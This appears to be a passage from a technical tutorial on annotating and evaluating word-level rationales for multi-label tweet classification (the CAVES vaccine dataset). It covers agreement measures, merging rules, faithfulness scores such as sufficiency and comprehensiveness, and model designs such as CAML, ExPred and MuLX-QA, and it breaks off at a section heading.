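1. Three pairs of annotators and nine words make 27 comparisons. The annotators differ in four of them, two over "Trump" and two over "vaccine", so Dₒ = 4/27 = 0.148.
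2. Their 27 answers include 6 yeses and 21 noes. Two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 6 × 21 / (27 × 26), so Dₑ = 0.359.
3. α = 1 − 0.148/0.359 = 0.59.

For the two people who marked different words in a 30-word tweet, alpha is −0.02, about what chance would produce.

Alpha depends on the length of the text as well as on the marks. If the vaccine tweet had another 21 words that nobody marked, alpha would rise from 0.59 to 0.65, while every version of IoU would stay the same. Alpha is also sensitive to a few disagreements when one answer is much more common than the others. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), whose annotators marked personal details to hide, found that one dominant label made the expected disagreement very low, which lowered alpha.

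A more basic problem is that people don't decide about each word separately. Someone who marks "Trump vaccine" makes one decision, but the calculation counts it as two independent decisions. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) describes estimating chance agreement for spans as an open problem.

### Agreement on spans with gaps and overlaps

Krippendorff introduced unitized alpha in 1995, a version of his alpha for annotators who choose where each segment begins and ends. It compares the lengths of text on which their segments coincide, so it reflects partial overlap. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that alpha in general is slower to run than Fleiss' kappa, harder to interpret and more complicated to implement, especially in the unitized version.

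For one label, with words as the unit of length, it gives the same 0.59. Mathet (2016) confirms in the software manual *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* that the two versions are equal when every unit has the same size and nobody skipped any. Counting characters instead gives 0.53, because the disputed part, "Trump vaccine", is two of the tweet's nine words but 13 of its 41 characters.

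Mathet warns that unitized alpha can't handle overlapping segments from the same annotator, and his program won't load them. B's rationales for Political and Country would cause this problem, because both contain "vaccine". Calculating alpha separately for each label avoids it. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) does this for the parts of a court opinion, treating the characters inside spans of one label as marked and all others as unmarked. Alpha was 0.88 for background facts but 0.45 for procedural history, a difference that a single figure for the whole dataset would have hidden.

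Gaps cause no error in the calculation, but B's "Russian ... vaccine" counts as two separate Country segments. Mathet's program also assumes that the text ends at the last marked segment unless the user enters its length. Without that length, it would return 0.59 instead of 0.65 in the example with 21 extra words.

The gamma measure, which Mathet and two colleagues introduced in 2015, pairs each annotator's segments with the others' so that the total mismatch in position and label is as small as possible, then compares that mismatch with what chance would produce. It can handle overlapping segments because it compares whole segments and doesn't need one label per word. But B's "vaccine" would be a separate segment with no partner in A's marks, as if B had given a second reason.

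Gamma also gives credit for segments that are close together but don't overlap. This is sensible when annotators are trying to mark the same boundary and miss it slightly. It is less suitable for rationales, since "Trump" and "vaccine" can appear next to each other without being interchangeable as reasons.

Gamma is undefined when one annotator marks nothing, as D does for Country. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) therefore skips such texts when calculating gamma and scores them separately. This score is 1 if nobody marked anything and falls with each segment that only one side marked.

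Another common method is to treat one annotator's spans as predictions and the other's as the correct answers, and calculate F1 with credit only for exact matches. It can rank pairs of annotators differently from IoU:

| Pair | IoU | Exact-span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.33 | 0.67 |

B and C share the most words but have the lowest F1, because "vaccine" and "Trump vaccine" don't match exactly. According to James, there is no standard scale for judging whether an F1 or a gamma is good, so these scores are more useful for comparing labels or annotators within a project than for comparing datasets.

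### How CAVES combined the marks

Poddar and colleagues kept a label if at least two of the four annotators had chosen it, then took the union of the words those annotators had marked for it. Country has three votes here, so they kept it, and its rationale becomes "Russian ... Trump vaccine".

They chose the union after looking at about 100 tweets, because they felt the intersection left too little information to train a classifier. Their description suggests that "intersection" meant the words that at least two annotators marked, as in their agreement measure, rather than the words that all of them marked. If so, the choice made no difference in the 60% of tweets with complete overlap, where every marked word had at least two marks.

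| Rule | Words kept for Country |
|---|---|
| Union: anyone marked it | Russian ... Trump vaccine |
| Majority: at least two of the three marked it | Russian ... vaccine |
| Intersection: all three marked it | Russian |

The majority rule gives the best result here. The intersection drops "vaccine", though two of the three annotators marked it. The union keeps C's slip, so the Country rationale contains the whole Political rationale, "Trump vaccine", including a politician's name. This partly defeats the purpose of marking the labels separately.

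The union is better when annotators pick different clues that are each enough to justify the label. If one of two annotators marks "53 dead" in the Gibraltar tweet and the other marks "Vaccine Deaths", the intersection is empty. The majority is also empty, because with two annotators it is the same as the intersection. Such cases are likely in CAVES because the instructions asked for only a few keywords.

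Poddar and colleagues checked that taking the union didn't mark too much text. The rationales cover less than 30% of the text in more than 80% of tweets, and more than 80% of the text in fewer than 1%. Those few tend to be short tweets that are nearly all relevant, such as one saying that the vaccine won't save others "or even those vaccinated". These figures show that the rationales are short, but not that they contain the right words. For example, "Trump" makes the Country rationale in the vaccine tweet only one word longer.

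The union also tends to grow with the number of annotators who chose the label, since each one may add stray words. Some of the differences in rationale length between labels may therefore reflect how obvious each label was rather than how much of the tweet supports it.

### Different groups, different words

Merging assumes that the people who marked the words are interchangeable. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) tested this by collecting rationales from 744 people in six groups of equal size, which combined two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). The texts were 480 sentences from customer reviews, 263 from film reviews and 500 common-sense questions. One person from each group labelled each text and marked the words that supported the label.

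The study compared rationales only where all six annotators had chosen the same label, which left 209 customer reviews, 152 film reviews and 161 common-sense questions. It measured agreement with token-F1, which for a pair of rationales equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 1/2 gives a token-F1 of 0.67. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other annotators. Young Black annotators' rationales were the least similar for both kinds of review, but not for the questions.

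Length may explain some of this, because two rationales of different lengths can't match perfectly. On the film reviews, young Black annotators marked 25% of the words on average and young White annotators 33%. But on the customer reviews, young Black annotators marked 32.5%, close to the overall average, and still agreed less with the others.

The larger weakness is that only one person from each group marked each text. The study can show that young Black annotators differed from the other groups, but not whether they agreed with one another. This makes it hard to separate a group's way of reading from ordinary differences between individuals.

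Jakobsen and colleagues also trained 16 language models on the tasks and compared the words that most influenced each model with the words each group marked. In the sentiment tasks, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, but on the film reviews they matched young White annotators better than older White annotators. Across models, the average gap in token-F1 between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054, compared with an average score of 0.29. Larger models did not have smaller gaps.

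If groups of annotators do differ, the merging rule determines whose reasons are kept. A majority vote removes words that only a minority marked, while a union keeps them along with any mistakes. CAVES can't show how much this matters, because all its annotators were graduates aged 20 to 30 who worked for one firm. Their similarity may also be part of why their marks overlapped so often.

### Soft rationales

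A soft rationale gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, which avoids the need to choose a rule. For Country, "Russian" gets 1, "vaccine" 0.67, "Trump" 0.33 and every other word 0.

Mathew and colleagues did this for HateXplain, averaging the masks of the two or three people who marked each post. They then used a softmax function to turn the averages into weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each average and divides each result by their total. For the vaccine tweet, this gives "Russian" a weight of only 0.23, and the six words that nobody marked share half the total weight. Mathew and colleagues therefore divided the averages by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 0.2, "Russian" gets 0.79, "vaccine" 0.15 and "Trump" 0.03. The unmarked words get almost no weight, but "vaccine", which two of the three people marked,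 now has less than a fifth of the weight of "Russian". The temperature affects how much of the disagreement reaches the model, and they tuned it on a validation set.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared soft rationales with merged ones. They used HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts had labelled as offensive or not. The experts agreed more than HateXplain's crowd workers. Alpha for the rationales was 0.62 against 0.49, and the average IoU between annotators was 0.67 against 0.35. (The paper prints the same dataset name beside both IoU figures, but the order and the alphas suggest which is which.)

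The comparison below uses BERT, a widely used language model, trained with different versions of the human marks. The training method, called SRA, trains the model to pay attention to the marked words. A hard rationale contains the words that a majority of annotators marked. The two soft versions differ in the formula for penalising mismatches. The IoU score measures how well the model's words match the annotators', and the ranking score measures how well the model ranks marked words above unmarked ones.

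| Rationale used in training | HateXplain: label accuracy | IoU score | Ranking | HateBRXplain: label accuracy | IoU score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.694 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.725 | 0.896 | 0.105 | 0.663 |
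| Soft, KL divergence | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions do better on both hard and soft measures, but these results only partly support that. On HateBRXplain, hard rationales gave the best ranking score and, by a wide margin, the best IoU score. On HateXplain, a soft version gave the best ranking score, but random words gave the highest IoU score, which is a reason to distrust that score if the words came from the whole post. On most of these scores, the two soft versions also differ more from each other than the better one differs from the hard version.

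Softer versions did help models predict how the votes were split on HateXplain. Soft accuracy, which credits a model for the probability it gives to each annotator's choice, rose from 0.644 with hard rationales to about 0.70 with soft ones. The soft versions also used soft labels, so the gain may not come from the rationales. However, the union version kept the majority labels and reached 0.692, which suggests that the extra words helped. Every result comes from a single random seed, and the significance tests compare the scoring measures, not the training methods.

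A majority vote can discard evidence for a minority label. In one HateXplain post that insults people who support immigration, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and a third chose "offensive". The third annotator's marks have an IoU of 0.56 and 0.44 with the other two annotators' marks, which have an IoU of 0.83 with each other. Only the third annotator marked the word "idiot", so a majority vote deletes it, although it is probably the best evidence for the "offensive" label.

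This reading assumes that the same people made the marks and the labels. HateXplain's files don't record who made which marks, so the person who marked "idiot" may not be the one who voted "offensive".

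## Scoring the rationales a model produces

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a reason that the model never used.

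Human marks serve as the usual test of plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers delete words and see whether the prediction changes.

### Scoring the vaccine tweet

Suppose the reference for the vaccine tweet is the second annotator's version, which marks "Trump vaccine" (words 8 and 9) for Political and "Russian ... vaccine" (words 5 and 9) for Country. A model marks "Trump vaccine" for Political but only "Russian" for Country. It also wrongly adds the label Side-effect and marks "vaccine" as the reason.

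Token-level F1 treats each word as a separate item. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number the model marked, and recall is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2 × shared / (model's words + reference words). For Country, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

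IoU-F1, from *ERASER*, counts a model's span as correct if its IoU with any reference span is more than 0.5. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because one extra word would make a span count as wrong even though it usually doesn't change the meaning.

The CAVES score counts label-rationale pairs. A pair is correct if its label is in the reference and its rationale has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference rationale for that label. All the words marked for a label count as one rationale, even if there are gaps between them.

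All of these scores reduce to F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + reference), but they count different things:

| Score | Correct | Predicted | Reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, words pooled across labels | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Token F1, each word counted with its label | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| IoU-F1, spans within each label | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Pair F1, IoU of at least 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
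| Pair F1, IoU of more than 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |

The pooled score is perfect even though one label is wrong and another has an incomplete rationale. The last two rows differ only in how they treat "Russian", which has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the reference for Country.

Published scores differ on whether an IoU of exactly 0.5 counts as a match. Poddar and colleagues accept it and cite *ERASER*, although *ERASER* requires more than 0.5. Mendez Guzman and colleagues also require more than 0.5 in their forced-labour study. An IoU of exactly 0.5 is common when rationales are short, since one shared word out of two is enough to produce it, so the choice could matter a lot for data like MDACE.

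Scores under both rules also depend heavily on the reference. The same output scores 0.80 under either rule against the published marks, where the Country rationale is just "Russian". With the second annotator's reference, "vaccine" alone would also count as the reason for Country under the looser rule.

With any cutoff, a near miss counts as a complete failure. In the MuLX-QA paper, Poddar and colleagues found that quite a few predictions were slightly too long or too short, with an IoU just under 0.5.

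Some models give every word a score instead of choosing a set. *ERASER* evaluates these by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when marked words rank above the others. For example, if the words marked for Country are "Russian" and "vaccine", and a model ranks "Russian" first, "Trump" second and "vaccine" third, precision is 1 at the first marked word and 2/3 at the second. Averaging the two, a common way to calculate the area, gives 0.83. This measure doesn't need a cutoff, but choosing which words to highlight for a reader still does.

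### Words without positions

The MuLX-QA paper compares rationales as sets of words, ignoring their positions in the tweet and dropping punctuation and articles. This changes nothing in the example above, because "Russian", "Trump" and "vaccine" each occur once.

It does matter for a model that can return only unbroken spans, as MuLX-QA does. For Country, such a model might return "Russian nor a Trump vaccine" (words 5 to 9). Scored by position, this span shares two of five words with the reference, an IoU of 0.4, so the pair counts as wrong. If the scoring drops the article "a", the span shares two of four words, an IoU of 0.5, and the pair counts as correct under the paper's rule.

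Ignoring positions can also reward a model for marking the right word in the wrong place. If the reference for the Gibraltar tweet is "Vaccine Deaths" and the model marks only "deaths" in "COVID deaths", the two rationales share no positions. Compared as sets of words, they have an IoU of 0.5 if the program ignores capitalization.

Ignoring positions still makes sense when annotators marked only some of the evidence, because the model may mark another mention that is just as good. Cheng and colleagues therefore score MDACE both with and without positions. The table shows one model's F1 on the two sets of charts.

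| Charts | Coders marked | Token F1 | Without positions | Exact-span F1 | Without positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | Enough evidence | 0.372 | 0.525 | 0.245 | 0.378 |
| Professional-fee | All the evidence | 0.365 | 0.414 | 0.281 | 0.277 |

Ignoring word positions raises scores much more on the charts where coders stopped once they had marked enough evidence, which suggests that many apparent errors there were other valid mentions. The two sets of charts differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a matching word can have the wrong meaning in its context. For example, "hr" can mean heart rate or hour.

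Matching strings still misses synonyms and related forms. Beckh and colleagues looked at the MDACE cases where a model's evidence shared no tokens with the coder's. Two of the researchers compared only the words and judged that 46% of the cases from one model and 53% from another agreed in wording or meaning, such as "obese" for "obesity". They had only basic medical knowledge and recommend that experts repeat the check.

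Beckh and colleagues also propose a looser category, the proximate match, for readers who only need to find the right part of a long record. Every reference span must share at least one token with the model's evidence, and any other token the model marked must be within 10 tokens of a reference span. That would be too loose for tweets, since in the vaccine tweet every word is within 10 words of every other.

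### Which labels get a score

MDACE scores the evidence for every code in the reference, including codes the model failed to predict. It does not score the evidence for wrongly predicted codes, because the reference has no evidence to compare it with.

On the vaccine tweet, this method would ignore the Side-effect label. For the reference labels, the model marked three words, all correct, and the reference has four, so the token F1 would be 0.86. Even if the model had missed the label Country, the words it marked for Country would still count.

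This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can find the evidence for a given label. But a hospital coder sees only the codes the model predicts, and has to deal with the wrong ones. Beckh and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report at least how many wrong codes they left out. The CAVES score includes wrong labels, but a low score can come from poor labels, poor rationales or both. Reporting label F1 alongside it helps separate the two.

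### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Nobody has a reference for what a model really used, so *ERASER* tests faithfulness by deletion. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to one label for the full text x, and let r be the rationale for that label. The two scores are:

- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), where the model sees only the rationale;
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), where the model sees everything except the rationale.

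A good rationale contains the words the prediction depends on, so removing the other words should hardly lower the probability (a low sufficiency score), while removing the rationale should lower it a lot (a high comprehensiveness score).

The forced-labour study rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r));
- comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x without r)).

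Mendez Guzman and colleagues cite *ERASER* for these definitions, but their sufficiency scale is reversed, so a score of 0.9, which is good in their paper, would be very poor in *ERASER*.

In a multi-label task, each calculation uses one label's probability and that label's rationale. The table uses invented probabilities for a model that returns "Trump vaccine" as its rationale for Political and "Russian" as its rationale for Country.

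| | Political | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, full tweet | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability, rationale only | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Probability, rationale removed | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency, *ERASER* (lower is better) | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency, rescaled (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness, both forms (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The rescaled form doesn't show that the model became more confident in Political when it saw only "Trump vaccine". For the same reason, readers can't convert averages from one form to the other. The average *ERASER* sufficiency here is 0.075, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.925, but the average of the rescaled scores is 0.90.

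Even a useless rationale can have a high rescaled sufficiency. If a model gives a label a probability of only 0.30, that probability can fall by at most 0.30, so any rationale scores at least 0.70. This may partly explain why every model in the forced-labour study scored at least 0.89.

For models that score every word, *ERASER* removes or keeps the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. This makes sense for long documents, but in a nine-word tweet the first three cutoffs come to less than one word.

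Another version measures the effect on accuracy instead of on a label's probability. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) removed the words that a medical coding model weighted most, or kept only those words, and measured the change in precision among its top five or eight codes. If a code's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but the code stays in the top eight, the score doesn't change. The score also depends on which codes are officially correct. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers in tests of faithfulness, because an explanation should also be faithful when the prediction is wrong.

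### A match with human marks can mislead

A model can match the annotators' marks perfectly without using the marked words to predict the label. The multi-task model in the CAVES paper, for example, predicts labels with one output layer and marks words with another. Training can teach the second layer to mark "Russian" while the first predicts Country from something else.

Asking people to judge faithfulness doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, though none of the highlights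 reflects how the model decided.

A rationale can also look wrong to a person but be faithful to the model. Beckh and colleagues found models marking a drug such as acyclovir as evidence for shingles. A coder might reject this, since a drug given after a diagnosis doesn't explain it. But if the model relied on the drug's name, a rationale without it would look better to the coder and be less faithful.

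*ERASER* includes results where a method does well on one of the two qualities but not the other. DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the words in film reviews, using the same classifier throughout. Attention uses the weights the model gives tokens when it combines them. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results.

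| Method | Agreement with people (ranking) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The words attention picked agreed best with people's choices, but attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three non-random methods. LIME was barely better than random at matching people, yet removing the words it picked affected the prediction most. On a dataset of sentence pairs, however, LIME did best on all three measures.

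### Why human rationales can score badly

If people mark the right words, deleting those words should change a good model's prediction. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets with models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a large neural language model, and found that human rationales often did poorly. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets.

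Four of their examples show different causes. The scores use the rescaled form, where 1 is best.

| Text and marks | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release year, without the album's title marked | 0.005 | 0.224 | People left out a necessary word |
| A comment with two personal attacks, only one of them marked | 1.0 | 0.001 | The unmarked attack was enough on its own |
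| A man who "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" in the other | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model hadn't learned the contrast |
| A friendly comment with nothing marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model predicts "no attack" by default |

The marks are the problem in the first two cases. In the third, the marks are reasonable and the low sufficiency comes from the model. In the fourth, an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient because the model gives the same answer when it sees no text. The label None in CAVES has the same problem, and its comprehensiveness is always 0 because there is nothing to remove.

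Carton and colleagues correct for the model's default answer by measuring how far the probability falls when the model sees an empty text. Suppose the model above gives Country a probability of 0.10 with no text. The largest expected fall is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Keeping only "Russian" lowered the probability by 0.20, so the normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Removing it lowered the probability by 0.75, so the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.75/0.80 = 0.94. In their data, the marks for friendly comments were barely more informative than an empty text after this correction.

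Another problem is that models train on whole texts but then classify fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone, its accuracy on marked words improved on four of the six datasets, so some of the apparent insufficiency came from unfamiliar input. A low sufficiency score also may not mean lower accuracy. On a reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85, yet the model trained on full texts became more accurate when given only the marked sentences.

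They also deleted random parts of each rationale to test whether its words are redundant or depend on each other. If the words are redundant, sufficiency falls slowly, but comprehensiveness falls quickly because each deleted word returns to the rest of the text, where it can still support the label. If the words depend on each other, sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. By this test, the rationales in the three ordinary classification datasets were mostly redundant, like "53 dead" and "Vaccine Deaths". The words in "Russian ... vaccine" probably depend more on each other.

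Comparing models by these scores is therefore risky. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest possible deletion scores depend on how a model works internally. It proposes a correction that allows comparisons between models but takes a lot of computing. Deletion is only one way to test faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

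### When two labels need the same word

Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests assume each part of a text contributes independently to the prediction. Overlapping rationales break this assumption. Removing "Trump vaccine" to test the Political rationale leaves "I wont take a Russian nor a", which also lacks the word "vaccine" that the second annotator needed for Country.

The comprehensiveness score for Political is calculated only from the probability of Political, so it doesn't record any fall in the probability of Country. Researchers could check for such a fall by recording every label's probability after each deletion. The falls below are invented but match the earlier example.

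| Words removed | Fall in Political | Fall in Country |
|---|---|---|
| Trump vaccine | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Russian | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The fall of 0.35 has at least two possible explanations. Country may depend on "vaccine", as the second annotator thought, or the model may wrongly treat Trump's name as a sign of Country. Removing only "Trump" would help to tell these apart more than removing only "vaccine", because without "vaccine" the text reads "I wont take a Russian nor a Trump", which seems to be about people.

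Similar confusion is likely wherever labels often occur together, as Conspiracy and Ingredients do in CAVES. Beckh and colleagues found that a model gave both "anxiety" and "depression" as evidence for the depressive disorder code. Removing "anxiety" might lower that code's probability simply because patients often have both conditions.

Scoring one label at a time can even give good scores to a model that doesn't separate the labels at all. Suppose a model returns "Russian ... Trump vaccine" for both Political and Country. Keeping only those three words would probably preserve both predictions, and removing them would lower both, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness would look good. Against the second annotator's marks, the IoU is 2/3 for each label, so both pairs also pass either version of the CAVES rule. Against the published marks, the IoU for Country is only 1/3, which reveals the problem.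 The table of falls would also reveal it, since its two rows would be identical.

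## Models that predict each label together with its words

A model needs a part specific to each label to return different words for the labels Political and Country. Researchers have tried giving each label its own attention weights, its own row of output or its own question.

### CAML: attention weights for each label

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduces CAML, a model that assigns billing codes to hospital discharge summaries. The records came with codes but no marked evidence, so the model learns from labels alone. On average, a summary has about 1,500 tokens and 16 of the nearly 9,000 possible codes.

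CAML takes four steps. The last three use separate learned numbers (u, β and b) for each label.

1. It turns each word into a list of numbers and combines every stretch of ten neighbouring words into one list, hₙ, where n is the position in the text.
2. It scores each position by multiplying hₙ by u, and a softmax turns the scores into weights: αₙ = exp(u·hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u·hₘ).
3. It averages the positions using these weights, which gives a summary of the text for this label: v = Σₙ αₙhₙ.
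4. It converts the summary into a probability for the label, p = σ(β·v + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Training lowers the sum over all labels of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability that the text has the label, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. This formula doesn't include marked words, so words get high weights only because they help to predict the label.

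The attention weights clearly improved label prediction. About 71% of CAML's eight most confident codes were right, against 58% for a similar network without attention. To test the rationales, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician the four most important words for each of 100 predicted codes, with five words of context on either side, without telling him which method had chosen them. He found CAML's choice informative for 46 codes and highly informative for 22. The counts were 48 and 20 for a simple program that used no trained model and looked for words resembling the code's official description. The researchers left out cases where that program found no matching words. One physician's ratings of 100 codes are too little evidence to show which method is better, and he judged only plausibility.

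CAML did very badly on CAVES, with a pair F1 of 0.009. Much of this result is explained by the rule Poddar and colleagues used to choose rationales, which took the eight tokens with the highest weights for each predicted label. Eight tokens can reach an IoU of 0.5 only if the reference has between 4 and 16 tokens. For the vaccine tweet, the eight would be all but one of the words, so CAML would fail on both rationales even with perfect weights, since the IoU could be at most 1/8 with "Russian" and 1/4 with "Trump vaccine".

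Any fixed number has this problem, because attention weights have no natural cutoff. Each weight also covers a stretch of words, so if the CAVES experiment kept the original stretch of ten, a single weight covered more text than the whole vaccine tweet.

### The multi-task model: a mask for each label

The model that Poddar and colleagues built for the CAVES paper does learn from the marked words. Its encoder, the part that turns text into lists of numbers, is COVID-Twitter-BERT (CT-BERT), a large version of BERT trained on millions of tweets about the pandemic. The encoder produces one list for the tweet as a whole and one for each token, and two small output layers use them:

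- The label layer takes the list for the whole tweet and gives each of the 12 labels a probability. The model predicts every label that reaches 0.5.
- The rationale layer takes the list for each token and gives 12 probabilities, one per label, that the token belongs to that label's rationale. The cutoff is again 0.5.

The model then keeps the rationales for the labels it predicted and discards the rest. The probabilities below are invented.

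| | Label | Russian | nor | a | Trump | vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Country | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Side-effect | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

The output would be "Trump vaccine" for Political and "Russian ... vaccine" for Country, the same words the second annotator marked. Gaps and overlaps need no special treatment. The model also marks "vaccine" for Side-effect, but discards it because that label's probability is too low.

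*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) describes this general approach as two models that train at the same time and share most of their parameters. Nothing forces the two outputs to agree, so the model could predict Country and mark no words for it. The model also decides on each token separately, so it can drop a word from the middle of a phrase. To address this, Poddar and colleagues added a GRU, a layer that reads the tokens in sequence, before the rationale layer. This lowered the pair F1 from 0.396 to 0.334 on CAVES but raised it from 0.179 to 0.221 on HateXplain.

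### ExPred: predicting the label again from the words

*Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) introduces ExPred, a model meant to tie the label to the rationale. ExPred first learns to extract a rationale and predict the label together, as in the multi-task design. A second network then predicts the label again from the extracted words alone. The paper tests ExPred on film reviews, fact-checking and question answering, where each text has one label.

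Poddar and colleagues adapted ExPred to handle several labels. Their version multiplies the encoder's output for each token by the predicted rationales, then predicts the final labels from the result. This gives a weaker guarantee than the original that the labels depend only on the rationales, because the encoder's output for each token also reflects the words around it. If the rationale includes "Russian" but not "Trump", the label could still depend on "Trump".

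### Scores on CAVES

Poddar and colleagues split the tweets 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets, keeping the mix of labels similar in each. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 12 labels, and weighted F1 gives common labels more weight.

| Model | Label macro-F1 | Label weighted F1 | Pair precision | Pair recall | Pair F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-BERT, labels only | 0.692 | 0.742 | – | – | – |
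| Multi-task | 0.682 | 0.737 | 0.395 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Multi-task with GRU | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.330 | 0.338 | 0.334 |
| ExPred, adapted | 0.656 | 0.711 | 0.194 | 0.154 | 0.172 |
| CAML | 0.429 | 0.534 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The gap of 0.01 in macro-F1 between CT-BERT and the multi-task model is too small to show that either model is better. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of twelve labels, so a change of 0.12 in the F1 of a single label is enough to produce the gap. The Religious label has only around 13 tweets in the test set, and two of them could change its F1 by that much.

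Dividing pair F1 by label F1 in the table gives roughly the share of correct labels that also had a matching rationale, because both scores divide by the same total, the number of predicted plus reference labels. This is exact only if F1 is calculated over all labels at once, but the weighted F1 should be close. The share is about 54% for the multi-task model (0.396/0.737), 24% for ExPred and 2% for CAML. The models therefore differ much more in how well they pick the words than in how well they predict the labels.

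### MuLX-QA: a question for each label

MuLX-QA (Poddar et al., 2024) is based on models that answer questions by copying a passage from a text. Its input is a tweet followed by a question such as "Why is 'country' a reason for not taking vaccines?" Two output layers on top of a RoBERTa encoder give each position a probability of being the start of the answer and a probability of being the end.

The software adds a special "unknown" token after the tweet, and the model learns to return that token when the label doesn't apply, so the label has no separate output. A marker before the first word is the answer for labels that apply but have no marked words, such as None. In the vaccine tweet, the marker is at position 0, the nine words are at 1 to 9 and "unknown" is at 10.

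| Question about | Correct start | Correct end | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 8 | 9 | "Trump vaccine" |
| Country | 5 | 5 | "Russian" |
| Side-effect | 10 | 10 | Label absent |
| None | 10 | 10 | Label absent |

For each training tweet, the software creates one question for every label the tweet has and N "negative" questions about randomly chosen labels it lacks. If the tweet has a label other than None, one of the negative questions is always about None. In the main experiment on CAVES, N was 5, so the vaccine tweet produced seven questions.

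The loss for one question is −log P_start(s) − log P_end(e), where s and e are the correct start and end positions. If the model gives "Russian" a probability of 0.6 as the start and 0.7 as the end for Country, the loss is 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87. If it gives "unknown" 0.90 and 0.95 for Side-effect, the loss is 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. The same formula covers finding the words and rejecting the label, so there is no separate label loss to weight against it.

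To label a new tweet, the software runs all 12 questions. For each question, it takes the 20 most probable starts and the 20 most probable ends, then chooses the pair with the highest sum among those whose start comes before the end. Every answer other than "unknown" becomes a label with its rationale.

### Why the negative questions matter

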